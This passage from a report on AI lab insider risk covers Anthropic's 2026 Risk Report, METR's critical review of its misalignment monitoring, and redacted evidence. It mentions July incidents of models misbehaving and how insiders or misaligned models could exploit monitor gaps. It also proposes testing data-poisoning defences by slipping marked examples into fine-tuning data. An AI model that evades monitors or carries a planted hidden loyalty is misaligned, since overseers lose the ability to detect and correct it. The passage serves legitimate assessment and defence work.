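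Other changes Anthropic announced that day affect human insiders more directly. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It didn't publish how many accounts kept that access, which an assessor would need to know.

### METR's review and human insiders

The August report also raised Anthropic's risk rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubted that the company would notice if its models misbehaved, because the July incidents came to light only in a retrospective search after similar events at OpenAI.

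In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

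The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public had lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions before publication. Readers can therefore see METR's full judgment but not all the examples behind it. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's written report, so it assessed the company's argument but didn't test its systems.

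Redaction had a larger effect on another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. An assessor of insider controls should insist on the same right before starting, because a lab will have good security reasons to hide the details of its least protected route.

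METR's main reason for reassurance doesn't apply to human insiders. An experienced administrator can plan for months, hide their purpose and recognise which actions the monitors check, so a lab has to rely much more on the safeguards that METR criticised.

The criticism of monitoring partly applies to employees too. An employee who works through AI agents can exploit the same gaps that a misaligned model could, and may know about them in advance. However, some monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and people don't write their reasoning into a log. An employee may also type commands without using AI, which only ordinary security monitoring would record. But a lab can interview, dismiss or prosecute people, and the prospect may deter them.

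Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to addressing human insiders in a separate claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category covers misalignment caused on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data, so it could include an employee who trains in a secret loyalty. An assessor could test the claim by giving a tester a researcher's account and asking them to slip a few harmless, secretly marked examples into the fine-tuning data. If the examples reach a training run, the records should show who could have stopped them and why nobody did.
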